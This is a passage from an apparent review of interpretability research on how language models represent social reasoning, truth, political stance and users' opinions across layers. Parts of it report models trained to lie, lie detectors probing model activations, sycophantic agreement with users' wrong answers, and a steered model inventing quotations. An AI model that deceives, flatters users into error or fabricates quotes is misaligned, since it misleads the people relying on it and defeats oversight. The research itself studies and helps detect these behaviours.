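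They studied the neurons inside the feed-forward networks, not attention heads. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with small differences and different answers, such as "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition", followed by a question about how Ali feels. Patching more than a million neurons one at a time would take too long, so they estimated the effect of each:

effect ≈ (activation in the original − activation in the alternative) × gradient

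The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron would shift the model toward one answer over the other. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the difference between the prompts and influences the answer.

The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. To measure the overlap between two tasks, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Social tasks overlapped by 8.6% with each other and 3.0% with other tasks. This means that two social tasks share about 16% of their top neurons, while a social task and a non-social one share about 6%. Two random lists would share only 0.1%, so tasks in different domains also share many more neurons than expected by chance.

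Social neurons, like the important neurons for the other three domains, are mostly in the middle to late layers. Only language neurons are also common in early layers. The domains differ in which middle-to-late neurons are important, so a depth profile would not separate them.

Han and colleagues also took each task's top neurons, set them to the values they would have in another task's alternative prompt, and measured how many more errors the model made on that other task. Changing social neurons reduced accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on other social tasks and by 2.0 on non-social tasks. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but with only nine social tasks, the test had little power. Language neurons were far more specialized. Changing them reduced accuracy by 20.4 points on language tasks and by less than half a point on other tasks.

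Differences in vocabulary could explain some of this, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. However, the researchers found that the similarity of the prompts predicted the four domains much less well than the overlap in neurons did. GPT-2, which is too weak to do the reasoning tasks, also showed no clear separation between the three reasoning domains. These controls are useful, but they don't cover similarities between the answers. Three of the nine social tasks ask about emotions, with answers such as "joyful" and "sadness". Neurons that promote emotion words would count as shared social neurons, even if they didn't help work out how a character feels.

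More importantly, only one social task is about beliefs. Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside, and the model has to choose whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Nothing changes without Ali's knowledge, and there is no matching task with a photograph. Only eight of the 36 pairs of social tasks behind the 8.6% figure include this task.

### Do the results conflict?

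The two studies mostly measure different things. Han and colleagues studied neurons across tasks with different subject matter, while Sahin and colleagues studied attention heads across tasks with the same structure. A model could therefore have neurons that specialize in people and emotions and also use the same heads for any outdated record.

Sahin and colleagues' experiment could miss some components that respond to beliefs. They patched between pairs of belief stories, so a component that responds equally to true and false beliefs would have the same output in both, and patching it would do nothing. The right temporoparietal junction reportedly responds this way, and a counterpart in Qwen would not affect their comparison of outdated and up-to-date beliefs. If the counterpart carried the content of the belief, it might have appeared in the comparison where the answer changed, but the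 heads that mattered there were almost the same for photographs (correlation 0.96). A counterpart is therefore unlikely among the heads at the last token, but one could still exist at earlier tokens or in the feed-forward networks.

The false-photograph localiser has the opposite limitation. Its belief and photograph stories both involve outdated information, so units that track only outdated information should respond equally to both, and the localiser should leave them out. If models answer false-belief questions mainly with a mechanism shared by both kinds of story, lesions based on this localiser should have weak effects, as AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues found. But with ten stories per condition, they might have missed belief units even if there were many.

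A more direct test would add false beliefs, false photographs and copied lists to the 46 tasks. If the top neurons for false beliefs overlapped more with those for emotions and social norms than with those for photographs, models would have some mechanisms specialized for reasoning about minds. If they overlapped more with those for photographs and Python, the shared mechanism would extend from heads to neurons. The second outcome seems more likely for stories as simple as Alice's, where the model only has to choose between an old location and a new one.

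## In which layers does a model register whether a statement is true?

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a linear probe can separate true statements about cities from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4, but up to layer 10 it labels true sentences containing "not" as false and false ones as true. A direction that works for both kinds of sentence becomes dominant only around the middle of the model, and probes for whether counts and sums are correct succeed later still. Most of this research labels statements by whether they are true in the real world, so it concerns the model's own assessment, not what a character believes.

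### The search for a truth direction

A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. The simplest way to find one is to average a layer's activations over true statements, do the same for false ones, and subtract:

v = μ_true − μ_false

A new statement with activation x gets the score v · x, and a higher score means the statement looks more like the true ones.

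The idea grew out of attempts to build lie detectors. In 2022, Burns et al. published a method that used no labels and looked for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's activations for labeled statements about animals, companies, chemical elements and other subjects. It was fairly accurate on subjects left out of its training, but the statements were almost all affirmative.

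Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching to find where the 40-layer LLaMA-2-13B stores whether a statement is true. Their prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and they copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". The model's answer changed when they patched the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, where the logit lens already shows the answer word. They inferred that the model stores the truth value at the statement's last word and period, in layers up to about 15.

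True sentences also tend to be likely ones, so a truth direction might only reflect how predictable a text is. Negated sentences help separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most likely country, which would make the sentence false. The correlation between truth and likelihood was 0.85 for plain sentences about cities and −0.63 for negated ones, so a probe that tracked likelihood would fail on one of the two sets.

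Word choice doesn't explain the results either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of plain and negated sentences about cities, then tested it on negated sentences about Spanish vocabulary. The classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, while probes on the activations of two Llama-2 models had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

### Why "not" can reverse a probe

The best-known objection to truth probes is that they fail on negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA-30b at layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% when the scientific facts were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes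 had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions instead of one. They approximated a statement's activation as

x ≈ μ + τG + τpP

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is the polarity-invariant direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. P is the polarity-dependent direction, which points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

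| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | G + P |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | −G − P |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | G − P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −G + P |

A probe trained on affirmative sentences alone will find roughly the direction G + P. Its score for a true negated sentence is then

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

and its score for a false negated sentence is the same number with the opposite sign. The probe therefore handles negation correctly if G is longer than P, scores at chance if they are equally long, and gets everything backwards if P is longer.

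Bürger and colleagues took their measurements at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart. The direction learned from affirmative sentences didn't separate true negated sentences from false ones, as the formula predicts when G and P are about equally long. Adding sentences with "and" and "or" revealed no third direction of similar importance.

### Nine tasks, probed at every layer

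*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated this analysis on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, G's share was larger than P's, which was shrinking.

The probe results follow the same pattern. Poulis and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. A probe trained on plain facts had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, then generalized well in the middle layers. Layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues found two equally important directions, was a transition point.

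The early probes may mainly capture close association, a candidate Marks and Tegmark suggest. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe for association would be right about every plain sentence and wrong about every negated one. Poulis and colleagues say the probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but that can't be quite right, because a probe that only detected "not" would score 0.5 on a set of negated sentences, not 0. The early layers may have matched the city to its country without yet applying the negation. In LLaMA-2-13B, too, the directions for plain and negated sentences were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

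The nine tasks ranged from single facts to sums with three operations:

| Tasks | Example | When probes succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, one negated fact, or two facts joined by "and" | The city of Paris is not in Australia | early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| Counting in a list of two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
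| Counting in a list of five cities, or two counts in a list of six | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | late layers, imperfectly |
| Sums with one, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late layers, with clear separation only for one operation |

A list of two cities is easy because the model can check each city separately, without counting. With three cities, the AUROC of the best probes fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and longer lists reduced it only a little further. The probes' directions also transferred poorly between list lengths. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for one trained on lists of five.

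All four models in the study, from the Llama and Gemma families, had this difficulty with counting. But they have only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the questions. A small model may be unable to work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) without writing down the steps. If so, it wouldn't represent whether a statement about the result is true, and a probe would have nothing to detect. The harder statements were also longer, which may have made the probes less accurate.

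### Do later layers answer the negation objection?

Many researchers probe only one layer, which they choose with a variance ratio:

R = (|μ_true − μ|² + |μ_false − μ|²) / (variance among true statements + variance among false statements)

A high ratio means the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. It doesn't show whether the same direction works for other statements. Poulis and colleagues also found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks.

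Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used this ratio to pick one layer in each of eight Llama models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, Llama-3.1-70B on five, and its chatbot version on all six. They conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and attribute the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found to the model rather than the probes.

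Some of these failures may instead come from the choice of layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues used layer 12, where G and P are close to equally strong, but the same model handles negation well a few layers later. Llama-2-7B may also have a consistent direction in a later layer than the one they tested. Their comparison with a randomly weighted version of Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing. Probes scored 0.50 to 0.58 on that version and 1.0 on the trained model, so training creates the separation.

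Layer depth can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, however, because their probes failed in the last eighth of the model. They tested LLaMA-30b, an early model, on statements about science that were more varied than sentences about cities. They also used small neural networks instead of linear probes and read the token before the period, where Marks and Tegmark sometimes found that the activations mainly reflected the last word. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. For simple facts in newer models, the middle and later layers seem to have a direction that separates true statements from false ones even when the statements are negated.

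Even for affirmative facts, one direction may not be enough to separate true statements from false ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that the larger the share of facts a small model can't produce, the more a single direction underperforms a full linear probe.

### What instructions and context change

Most of these experiments show the model only a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction at the end of this prompt was almost at right angles to the direction for the statement alone. Other ways of asking gave directions similar to each other.

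Instructions also helped some probes generalize. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sums with one operation scored 0.96 on simple facts without instructions and 1.0 with them. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly without instructions but scored 0.96 with them. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mostly in transfer from counting to simple facts.

The controls suggest that the improvement depends on both the question and the word "Answer". When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer", the direction was again close to the original. When they kept "Answer" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright", the direction changed somewhat but transfer didn't improve. After a question and "Answer:", the model is about to reply, so the probe may be detecting the reply the model has prepared. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points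 out that as long as a model does what the prompt prescribes, a probe fitted to its activations can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. Telling which one the probe has found requires test cases in which the two differ.

The same problem affects *How Context Shapes Truth*, in which Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied what happens when a relevant passage accompanies a statement. They told four models to argue either for or against each statement. For each statement, they subtracted the activation just before the false reply from the activation just before the true reply, and called the difference a truth vector. They then measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without the passage.

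In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the vectors were nearly at right angles up to about layer 9 and most similar near layer 15. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, they began to converge at layers 14 to 16 and were most similar at layers 20 to 25. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In three of the models, these angles grew again in the late layers.

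The experiment measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, but the angles don't depend on which statements are true. For a true statement, the vector is the activation for arguing in favor minus the activation for arguing against. For a false statement, the subtraction is reversed. This flips the vectors both with and without the passage, so the angle between them stays the same, and the results would be identical if every truth label were wrong. Adarsh and colleagues also trained ordinary truth probes, which do depend on the labels, and these often worked best in the middle layers.

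### Is this the model's own belief?

If a model makes no use of a truth direction, that direction is a poor candidate for the model's belief. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested whether steering along such a direction affects truthfulness in a Llama model and a Qwen model, by adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. This worked at layers 8 to 20 of the Llama model and 8 to 18 of the Qwen model, most strongly in the middle of both, but had no effect at layer 4 of the Llama model. That fits the idea that the early separation reflects association, although the effect of steering also depends on how later layers respond. In the layers where steering worked, the best probe's direction had only 16% to 70% as much effect, so the most accurate direction for detecting truth was not the most effective one for steering.

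A model could also develop a truth direction mainly to judge how reliable its source is. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so recognizing one false statement helps the model predict the next. The model memorized individual facts within a few training steps, and more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. In this setting, the direction seems to represent how reliable the current text is, much as Andreas expected models to represent an author's beliefs. But the model can judge the text only against facts it has memorized, so the direction also depends on the model's own information.

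In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play experiments, the direction hardly moved when the model played Darwin, which gives some reason to attribute it to the model itself. The counting and arithmetic results are evidence against this, at least by Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion, because no single direction works for all nine tasks.

Lie detection is a harder test because a model's statement should differ from its belief when it lies. Bürger and colleagues used G, with a correction for negation, to classify Llama-3-8B's replies in role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent has a reason to hide a termite problem. Their method correctly classified 95% of the clear lies and clear truthful replies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The test included only 104 such replies, all from one model.

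In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked those hidden beliefs against the models' written reasoning. Both detectors that read activations did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because the check had favored beliefs visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, which seems right.

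### Competing answers and the final decision

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a belief by its role, as an internal representation that arises in response to a prompt and guides the reply, whether or not the model holds it to be true. If a prompt claims that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital, the model could have two competing beliefs, Paris and New York.

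The researchers let the model reason in writing before it answered and took activation vectors from that reasoning. They then inserted each vector in place of the x in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentioned Paris, for example, they counted the vector as encoding Paris. The score for a belief is the share of vectors that encode it, and they subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's.

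Without any false claim, the median difference was 0.61 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.45 in Gemma-3-27B. A bare false claim lowered it to 0.21 in Llama and −0.35 in Gemma, so the false answer became dominant in Gemma. Claims attributed to *Encyclopaedia Britannica* favored the false answer more than claims attributed to an anonymous Reddit post did.

To test whether these representations affect the decision, the researchers repeatedly intervened while the model was reasoning, adding a vector for the answer it had not chosen. Across both models and two tasks, this moved the final answers' scores in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Unrelated vectors had no similar effect. These cases include small shifts that left the answer unchanged, but the intervention also changed some final answers. The experiment is good evidence that competing candidate answers influence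 the decision, though it doesn't show that the model accepts any of them as true.

The scores come from layers 54 to 73 of 80 in Llama (relative depths of 0.68 to 0.91) and layers 46 to 60 of 62 in Gemma (0.74 to 0.97). These windows locate belief only roughly, because the researchers set the width at a quarter of the model and used 50 validation examples per experiment to choose the position with the clearest signal. Using all layers gave the same pattern with smaller differences. The method also detects only what the model can put into words, which may favor late layers. Stored knowledge competes with a claim in the prompt, and this competition may not involve the router that selects between a character's belief and reality.

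### A test with matched wording

Late layers can also produce striking patterns that have little to do with truth. In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B with the Jacobian lens, which works like the logit lens but first adjusts a layer's activation according to how changes at that layer affect the last layer on average. They separately added up the probabilities of words such as "false" and "myth", words such as "true" and "correct", and hedging words such as "maybe".

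In the first experiment, a reliable source stated a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the prompt ended with "Therefore, the claim that ... is". In layers 22 to 30, refuting words were up to 50,000 times as likely as with plain factual prompts. They then seemed to fade before the output, as if the model were suppressing them. In other prompts, where a user said they believed a common myth, hedging words dominated.

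None of these three patterns held in its original form when the researchers controlled for wording. When the template was the same but the second source agreed, refuting words were still roughly 250 to 3,000 times as likely as in the plain prompts, because a verdict naturally follows "the claim that ... is". Hedging was as common after true beliefs as after myths. When the model could continue writing freely, it stated its verdict in 17 of 20 cases, so it wasn't suppressing it.

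A different measure did survive:

B = log₁₀(probability of refuting words) − log₁₀(probability of supporting words)

B stays the same if a template makes both kinds of word 1,000 times as likely. In layers 22 to 30, B averaged between 0.7 and 1.7 when the second source disagreed, and between −0.8 and −1.7 when it agreed. B was positive in 18 of the 20 disagreements and negative in 17 of the 20 agreements.

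However, the claim was true in both conditions, so a measure of truth should have favored supporting words both times. B instead followed the last source, and the model often then called true claims false. These layers seem to represent the verdict the model is about to give, even when that verdict is wrong.

The prompts about users' beliefs come closer to testing truth, because some of the beliefs were true and others were myths. Myths moved B toward refutation by a factor of about 4 to 10 at every layer. But a famous myth might evoke the word "myth" just because the two often appear together. Negating each statement would help distinguish the effect of truth from this association, since "people use only 10% of their brains" and "people don't use only 10% of their brains" evoke the same myth but have opposite truth values.

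## In which layers is a political stance represented?

In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe can predict from about layer 14 of 32 whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote a tweet. Other studies find political information in the middle and late layers of similar models. But most of them measured party or ideology, which a probe can often predict from a text's subject or wording. Only a few come close to testing for stance, a position for or against a particular thing, and none of those rules out every other explanation.

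### Tweets from Congress

*The Amplifying Mirror* ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama-3.1-8B and trained a probe on each layer's residual stream to predict the author's party. It reports AUC (also called AUROC), which here is how often the probe scores a Republican's tweet higher than a Democrat's. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, rose from 0.67 to 0.89 over layers 5 to 13, and passed 0.92 at layer 14. It then rose slowly to 0.945 by the last layer.

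The study reports no test on held-out authors or topics, so some of this may come from recognizing individual politicians. For example, the study cites Senator Rand Paul's "Happy Festivus" tweet as having no partisan signal, but he tweets this every December, so a probe trained on his tweets from other years could still label it Republican.

The simple difference between the two parties' average activations had an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. *The Amplifying Mirror* takes this as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. That doesn't follow, because the successful probe also uses a single direction. If activations in each party have a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction for telling the parties apart is

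w = Σ⁻¹(μ_R − μ_D)

where μ_R and μ_D are the two averages. The simple difference leaves out Σ⁻¹, so it does badly when tweets also vary along it for other reasons, such as their topic.

The study then steered the model at layer 18 while it completed 150 prompts. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective" when steered left and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It also invented quotations from real politicians and experts.

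These results show that the direction affects what the model writes but doesn't always control the stance. The study prints completions for four policy prompts, and only two of them shifted as expected. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right. Adding justices to the Supreme Court has more support among Democrats, but the model called it a "grave threat" when steered left and partly defended it when steered right. When asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin and Portland after leftward steering and Oklahoma City and Omaha after rightward steering. The direction seems to represent a party's associations and favorite sources as well as its positions.

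### Imitating 552 politicians

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) studied the ideology that a model attributes to a named person. They asked three 32-layer models for a statement by each of 552 US politicians and started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". A probe then predicted the politician's DW-NOMINATE score from the output of each attention head at the end of those words. Political scientists compute this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

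Many heads in layers 10 to 20 ranked held-out politicians with Spearman correlations of around 0.8 between predicted and actual order. The best heads were in layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat (0.854), layer 16 of Mistral-7b-instruct (0.846) and layer 24 of Vicuna-7b (0.861). With randomly shuffled scores, the best head reached only about 0.15, so picking the best of a thousand heads doesn't explain the high correlations.

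Much of the correlation could still come from party alone. Suppose the parties are equal in size and every Democrat has a more liberal score than every Republican. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered each party's members at random would have a correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.854, it would also need a correlation of about 0.42 within each party. The probes therefore seem to detect some differences within parties, such as between moderate and very liberal Democrats, but less accurately than the overall correlation suggests.

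The probes also worked on 400 US news outlets without further training, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 across the three models. For 411 political parties outside the US, the correlation in Llama-2 was only 0.53. It was above 0.84 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but weak or negative in some other countries.

Steering gives the clearest evidence about which layers affect a model's political stance. When Kim and colleagues steered attention heads in the first 21 layers, steering strength correlated at 0.54 with the political slant of the resulting essays, as rated by GPT-4o. For heads in layers 22 to 32, the correlation was −0.02. Political information that a probe can detect in a late head may therefore have little effect on the position the model takes.

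### Why does one model have several peaks?

Studies of Llama-3.1-8B have found political information in quite different layers. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each attention head to distinguish liberal from conservative texts, using 1,280 of each. The best head was in layer 30, with 90% accuracy, and heads in layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 also exceeded 80%. Gurgurov and colleagues say this agrees with the work on politicians, but most of the best heads in that work were in the middle layers.

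Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that affect the model's own political answers. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a model on each of six topics, such as immigration, and picked the feed-forward neurons whose activations differed most between the two versions. Most of these neurons were in the topmost layers.

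In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) instead told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They found that the representations of words shifted to match the persona only in the second half of the model's layers.

| Study | What it measured | Where it looked | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Amplifying Mirror* | party of a tweet's author | residual stream | plateau from 14, highest at the end |
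| Gurgurov and colleagues | liberal or conservative text | single heads | best at 30, others at 11, 13 and 26–31 |
| Zhang and colleagues | effect of political training | feed-forward neurons | mostly the topmost |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | effect of a persona | residual stream | after about 16 |

These results are compatible. If party information is in the residual stream from layer 14, a head in layer 30 can copy it from earlier tokens, and a probe on that head will do well even though much earlier layers computed the information. The task also affects which layers matter, because imitating a politician requires recalling facts about a name, while classifying a text requires combining information from many words.

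Naming a single best layer can also be misleading when many layers score almost the same. On the tweets, the last layer was best, but its AUC was less than 0.03 higher than layer 14's. In Vicuna, the correlations for the best and tenth-best heads differed by only 0.012, about the standard error of a correlation of this size with 552 politicians. Vicuna is a further-trained version of Llama-2, and four heads are in the top ten of both models, so the two probably process a politician's ideology in much the same way, even though Vicuna's best head is nine layers later.

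The neuron results probably exaggerate the role of the top layers. Zhang and colleagues scored each neuron by

√(average of (a_right − a_left)²)

where a_right and a_left are its activations in the two versions as they read the same text. Changes from training accumulate from layer to layer, so a late neuron can differ a lot just because its input differs. A fairer score would divide by how much each neuron normally varies.

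Their patching results are more informative. About 4.35% of neurons passed the threshold for all six topics. Copying these neurons' activations from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic. A smaller group, about 0.65%, mostly affected the topic the researchers had used to find it. This suggests that a model has both a general political leaning and some neurons for particular issues, though the general group's wider effect may partly come from its size.

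### For or against what?

Suppose that a city charges people to drive into its center. One resident writes, "The charge is wonderful, and walking in town is a joy." Another writes, "The charge is a disaster, and the effect on shops is a nightmare." The topic is the same and the stances are opposite, so a probe that detects only the topic can't tell these texts apart. One that detects only sentiment can. Two more texts fix that:

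| Text | Sentiment | Stance on the charge | Stance on free entry for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge is wonderful, and walking in town is a joy. | positive | favor | against |
| Traffic before the charge was a nightmare, and ending it would be a disaster. | negative | favor | against |
| The charge is a disaster, and the effect on shops is a nightmare. | negative | against | favor |
| Driving in for free was a joy, and ending the charge would be wonderful. | positive | against | favor |

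A sentiment detector now scores 50% on stance toward the charge. Mistaking sentiment for stance is a serious concern because *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* finds that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. Sentiment also influences the labels researchers use. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) finds that, for nine of the 20 topics tested, a news article's sentiment toward the topic affected how liberal or conservative the article seemed to human or AI annotators.

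The last column swaps the target. *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025) points out that one text can have different stances toward different targets. A probe that ignores the target would score 50% across the two columns. This test only works at a token after the prompt has named the target, as with the color word in the story about Anna's cup.

Researchers should also train the probe on some topics and test it on others, such as nuclear power or school uniforms. Otherwise it might learn that people who mention shops tend to oppose the charge. In the tweet study, which split the activations at layer 18 into separate features, one of the features with the most weight responds to talk of voting rights. The 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Democrats, so it could help guess a party without representing anyone's position on a voting law.

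### The closest tests of stance

*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) controlled for topic by having GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the event in each of 970 news headlines. Linear probes on Llama3-8B improved markedly from layer 5 and were highly accurate from the middle layers onward. Topic alone can't explain this accuracy, because the left-leaning and right-leaning statements covered the same events.

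Wording might explain the probes' accuracy. The researchers gave GPT-4o definitions built around keywords such as "equality" and "market", which could have affected its vocabulary. This explanation is less likely because probes trained separately on economic, diplomatic, civil and social issues stayed accurate on statements from other sources, though a single left-right probe did worse. Some of those statements came from the same political quiz as the definitions, so the test was not fully independent.

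The early layers also seem to represent different issues too similarly. At layer 8, the direction for economic equality, a left-leaning position, had a similarity of 0.85 with the direction for authority in civil matters, a right-leaning one. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17. A probe at layer 8 could therefore distinguish the two sides correctly on one issue and get them backwards on another.

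Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, tested how small changes in wording affect a model's own stance. Four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with policy statements, such as one that event organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. The researchers then negated each statement, replaced a phrase with its opposite, or rearranged the sentence without changing its meaning. Depending on the change, 3.5% to 27.0% of Gemma-3-4B's clear answers were inconsistent with its original answer, compared with 0% to 14.3% for Qwen3-14B.

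They then copied the activation at the last token from the original run into the run with the changed statement. Patching the output of middle-to-late layers restored the original ratings. This result is informative because the effect starts well before the last layer, where such a patch always works.

The negated statements also suggest that the last token in these layers holds agreement with the sentence, or the rating itself, instead of a position on the issue. Suppose a model agrees that organizers should be able to request certificates, and disagrees that they should not. The patch restored the high rating, so the model agreed with the negated statement it had rejected. If the copied activation meant "in favor of certificates", later layers could still have applied the "not" and given a low rating. The position might be at earlier tokens, which Huang and colleagues didn't patch.

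Outside politics, there seem to be no layer-by-layer studies of stance. Research on stance detection, which Pangtey and colleagues survey, is mainly about labeling texts correctly. Even *Towards Transparent Stance Detection*, which aims for interpretable labels, asks the model for written reasons and doesn't examine its layers. Nobody knows whether a model would represent a reviewer's stance on a phone at the same depth as a senator's stance on abortion.

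### When a persona changes what is good and true

Matching sentiment gets harder when the model is playing a role, because the role changes which words the model represents as positive. Kozlowski and colleagues measured 9,493 common words at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, placing each on one axis from conservative to liberal and another from bad to good. Without a persona, the two positions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words closer to the liberal end tended to be closer to the good end when the model had a liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), as did words closer to the conservative end when it had a conservative one (0.79). With either persona, an ideology probe would largely overlap with a probe for approval.

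Judgments of truth also shifted, at least on contested subjects. The researchers trained a linear truth probe on uncontroversial facts, with no persona, and applied it to claims that liberals usually endorse. The median probability it assigned to these claims being true was 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and below 50% with the conservative one. On ordinary facts, the probe stayed accurate whichever persona the model had. These results fit the earlier finding that playing Darwin barely changed how the model marked true and false, and suggest that contested claims are an exception.

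However, these probes read the last token before the reply. Like some of the truth probes described earlier, they may therefore be detecting the answer the model is about to give rather than what it accepts as true.

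## At what depth does a user's opinion change the model's answer?

In Llama-3.1-8B, a user's opinion begins to affect the answer at about layer 12 of 32, and the model retrieves the answer in layers 17 and later. These figures come from research on sycophantic agreement, where the user names a wrong answer to a factual question ("I believe the answer is (B)") and a model that would otherwise answer correctly adopts it.

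This behavior makes an opinion easier to locate because researchers can run the same question with and without the sentence that states it, and any difference between the runs must come from that sentence. However, the sentence also repeats the wrong answer, so a component could be responding to the repetition rather than to someone's belief in it.

### A late shift in the logit lens

*When Truth Is Overridden* ran this comparison on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. Seven models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters agreed with the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. For two of them, the study used the logit lens to score each option x at each layer:

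score(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

where l_x is the option's logit, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest logits among the four options. In Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer and the user's answer scored about the same in the first ten layers. They separated in layers 16 to 19, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19. In Qwen2.5-7B, the turning point was layer 22 of 28. With an opinion in the prompt, the right answer never built up a strong lead, so the logit lens gives no sign that the model first settled on it and then gave it up.

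The study also measured how much the opinion changed the logit lens's predictions over the whole vocabulary. This change peaked later, at layer 27 in Qwen. For Llama, the paper gives the peak as layer 23 in one passage and layer 32 in another. Copying Llama's activations at the peak layer from the plain run into the opinion run cut agreement by 36%, and copying them from the opinion run into the plain run raised it to 47%.

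That 47% is about as often as Llama agrees with a real opinion (46% to 49% when the user also claims some level of expertise), so the patch seems to have transferred the whole effect. But a patch this late just copies in the finished answer, so the experiment doesn't show where the opinion changes the answer.

### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

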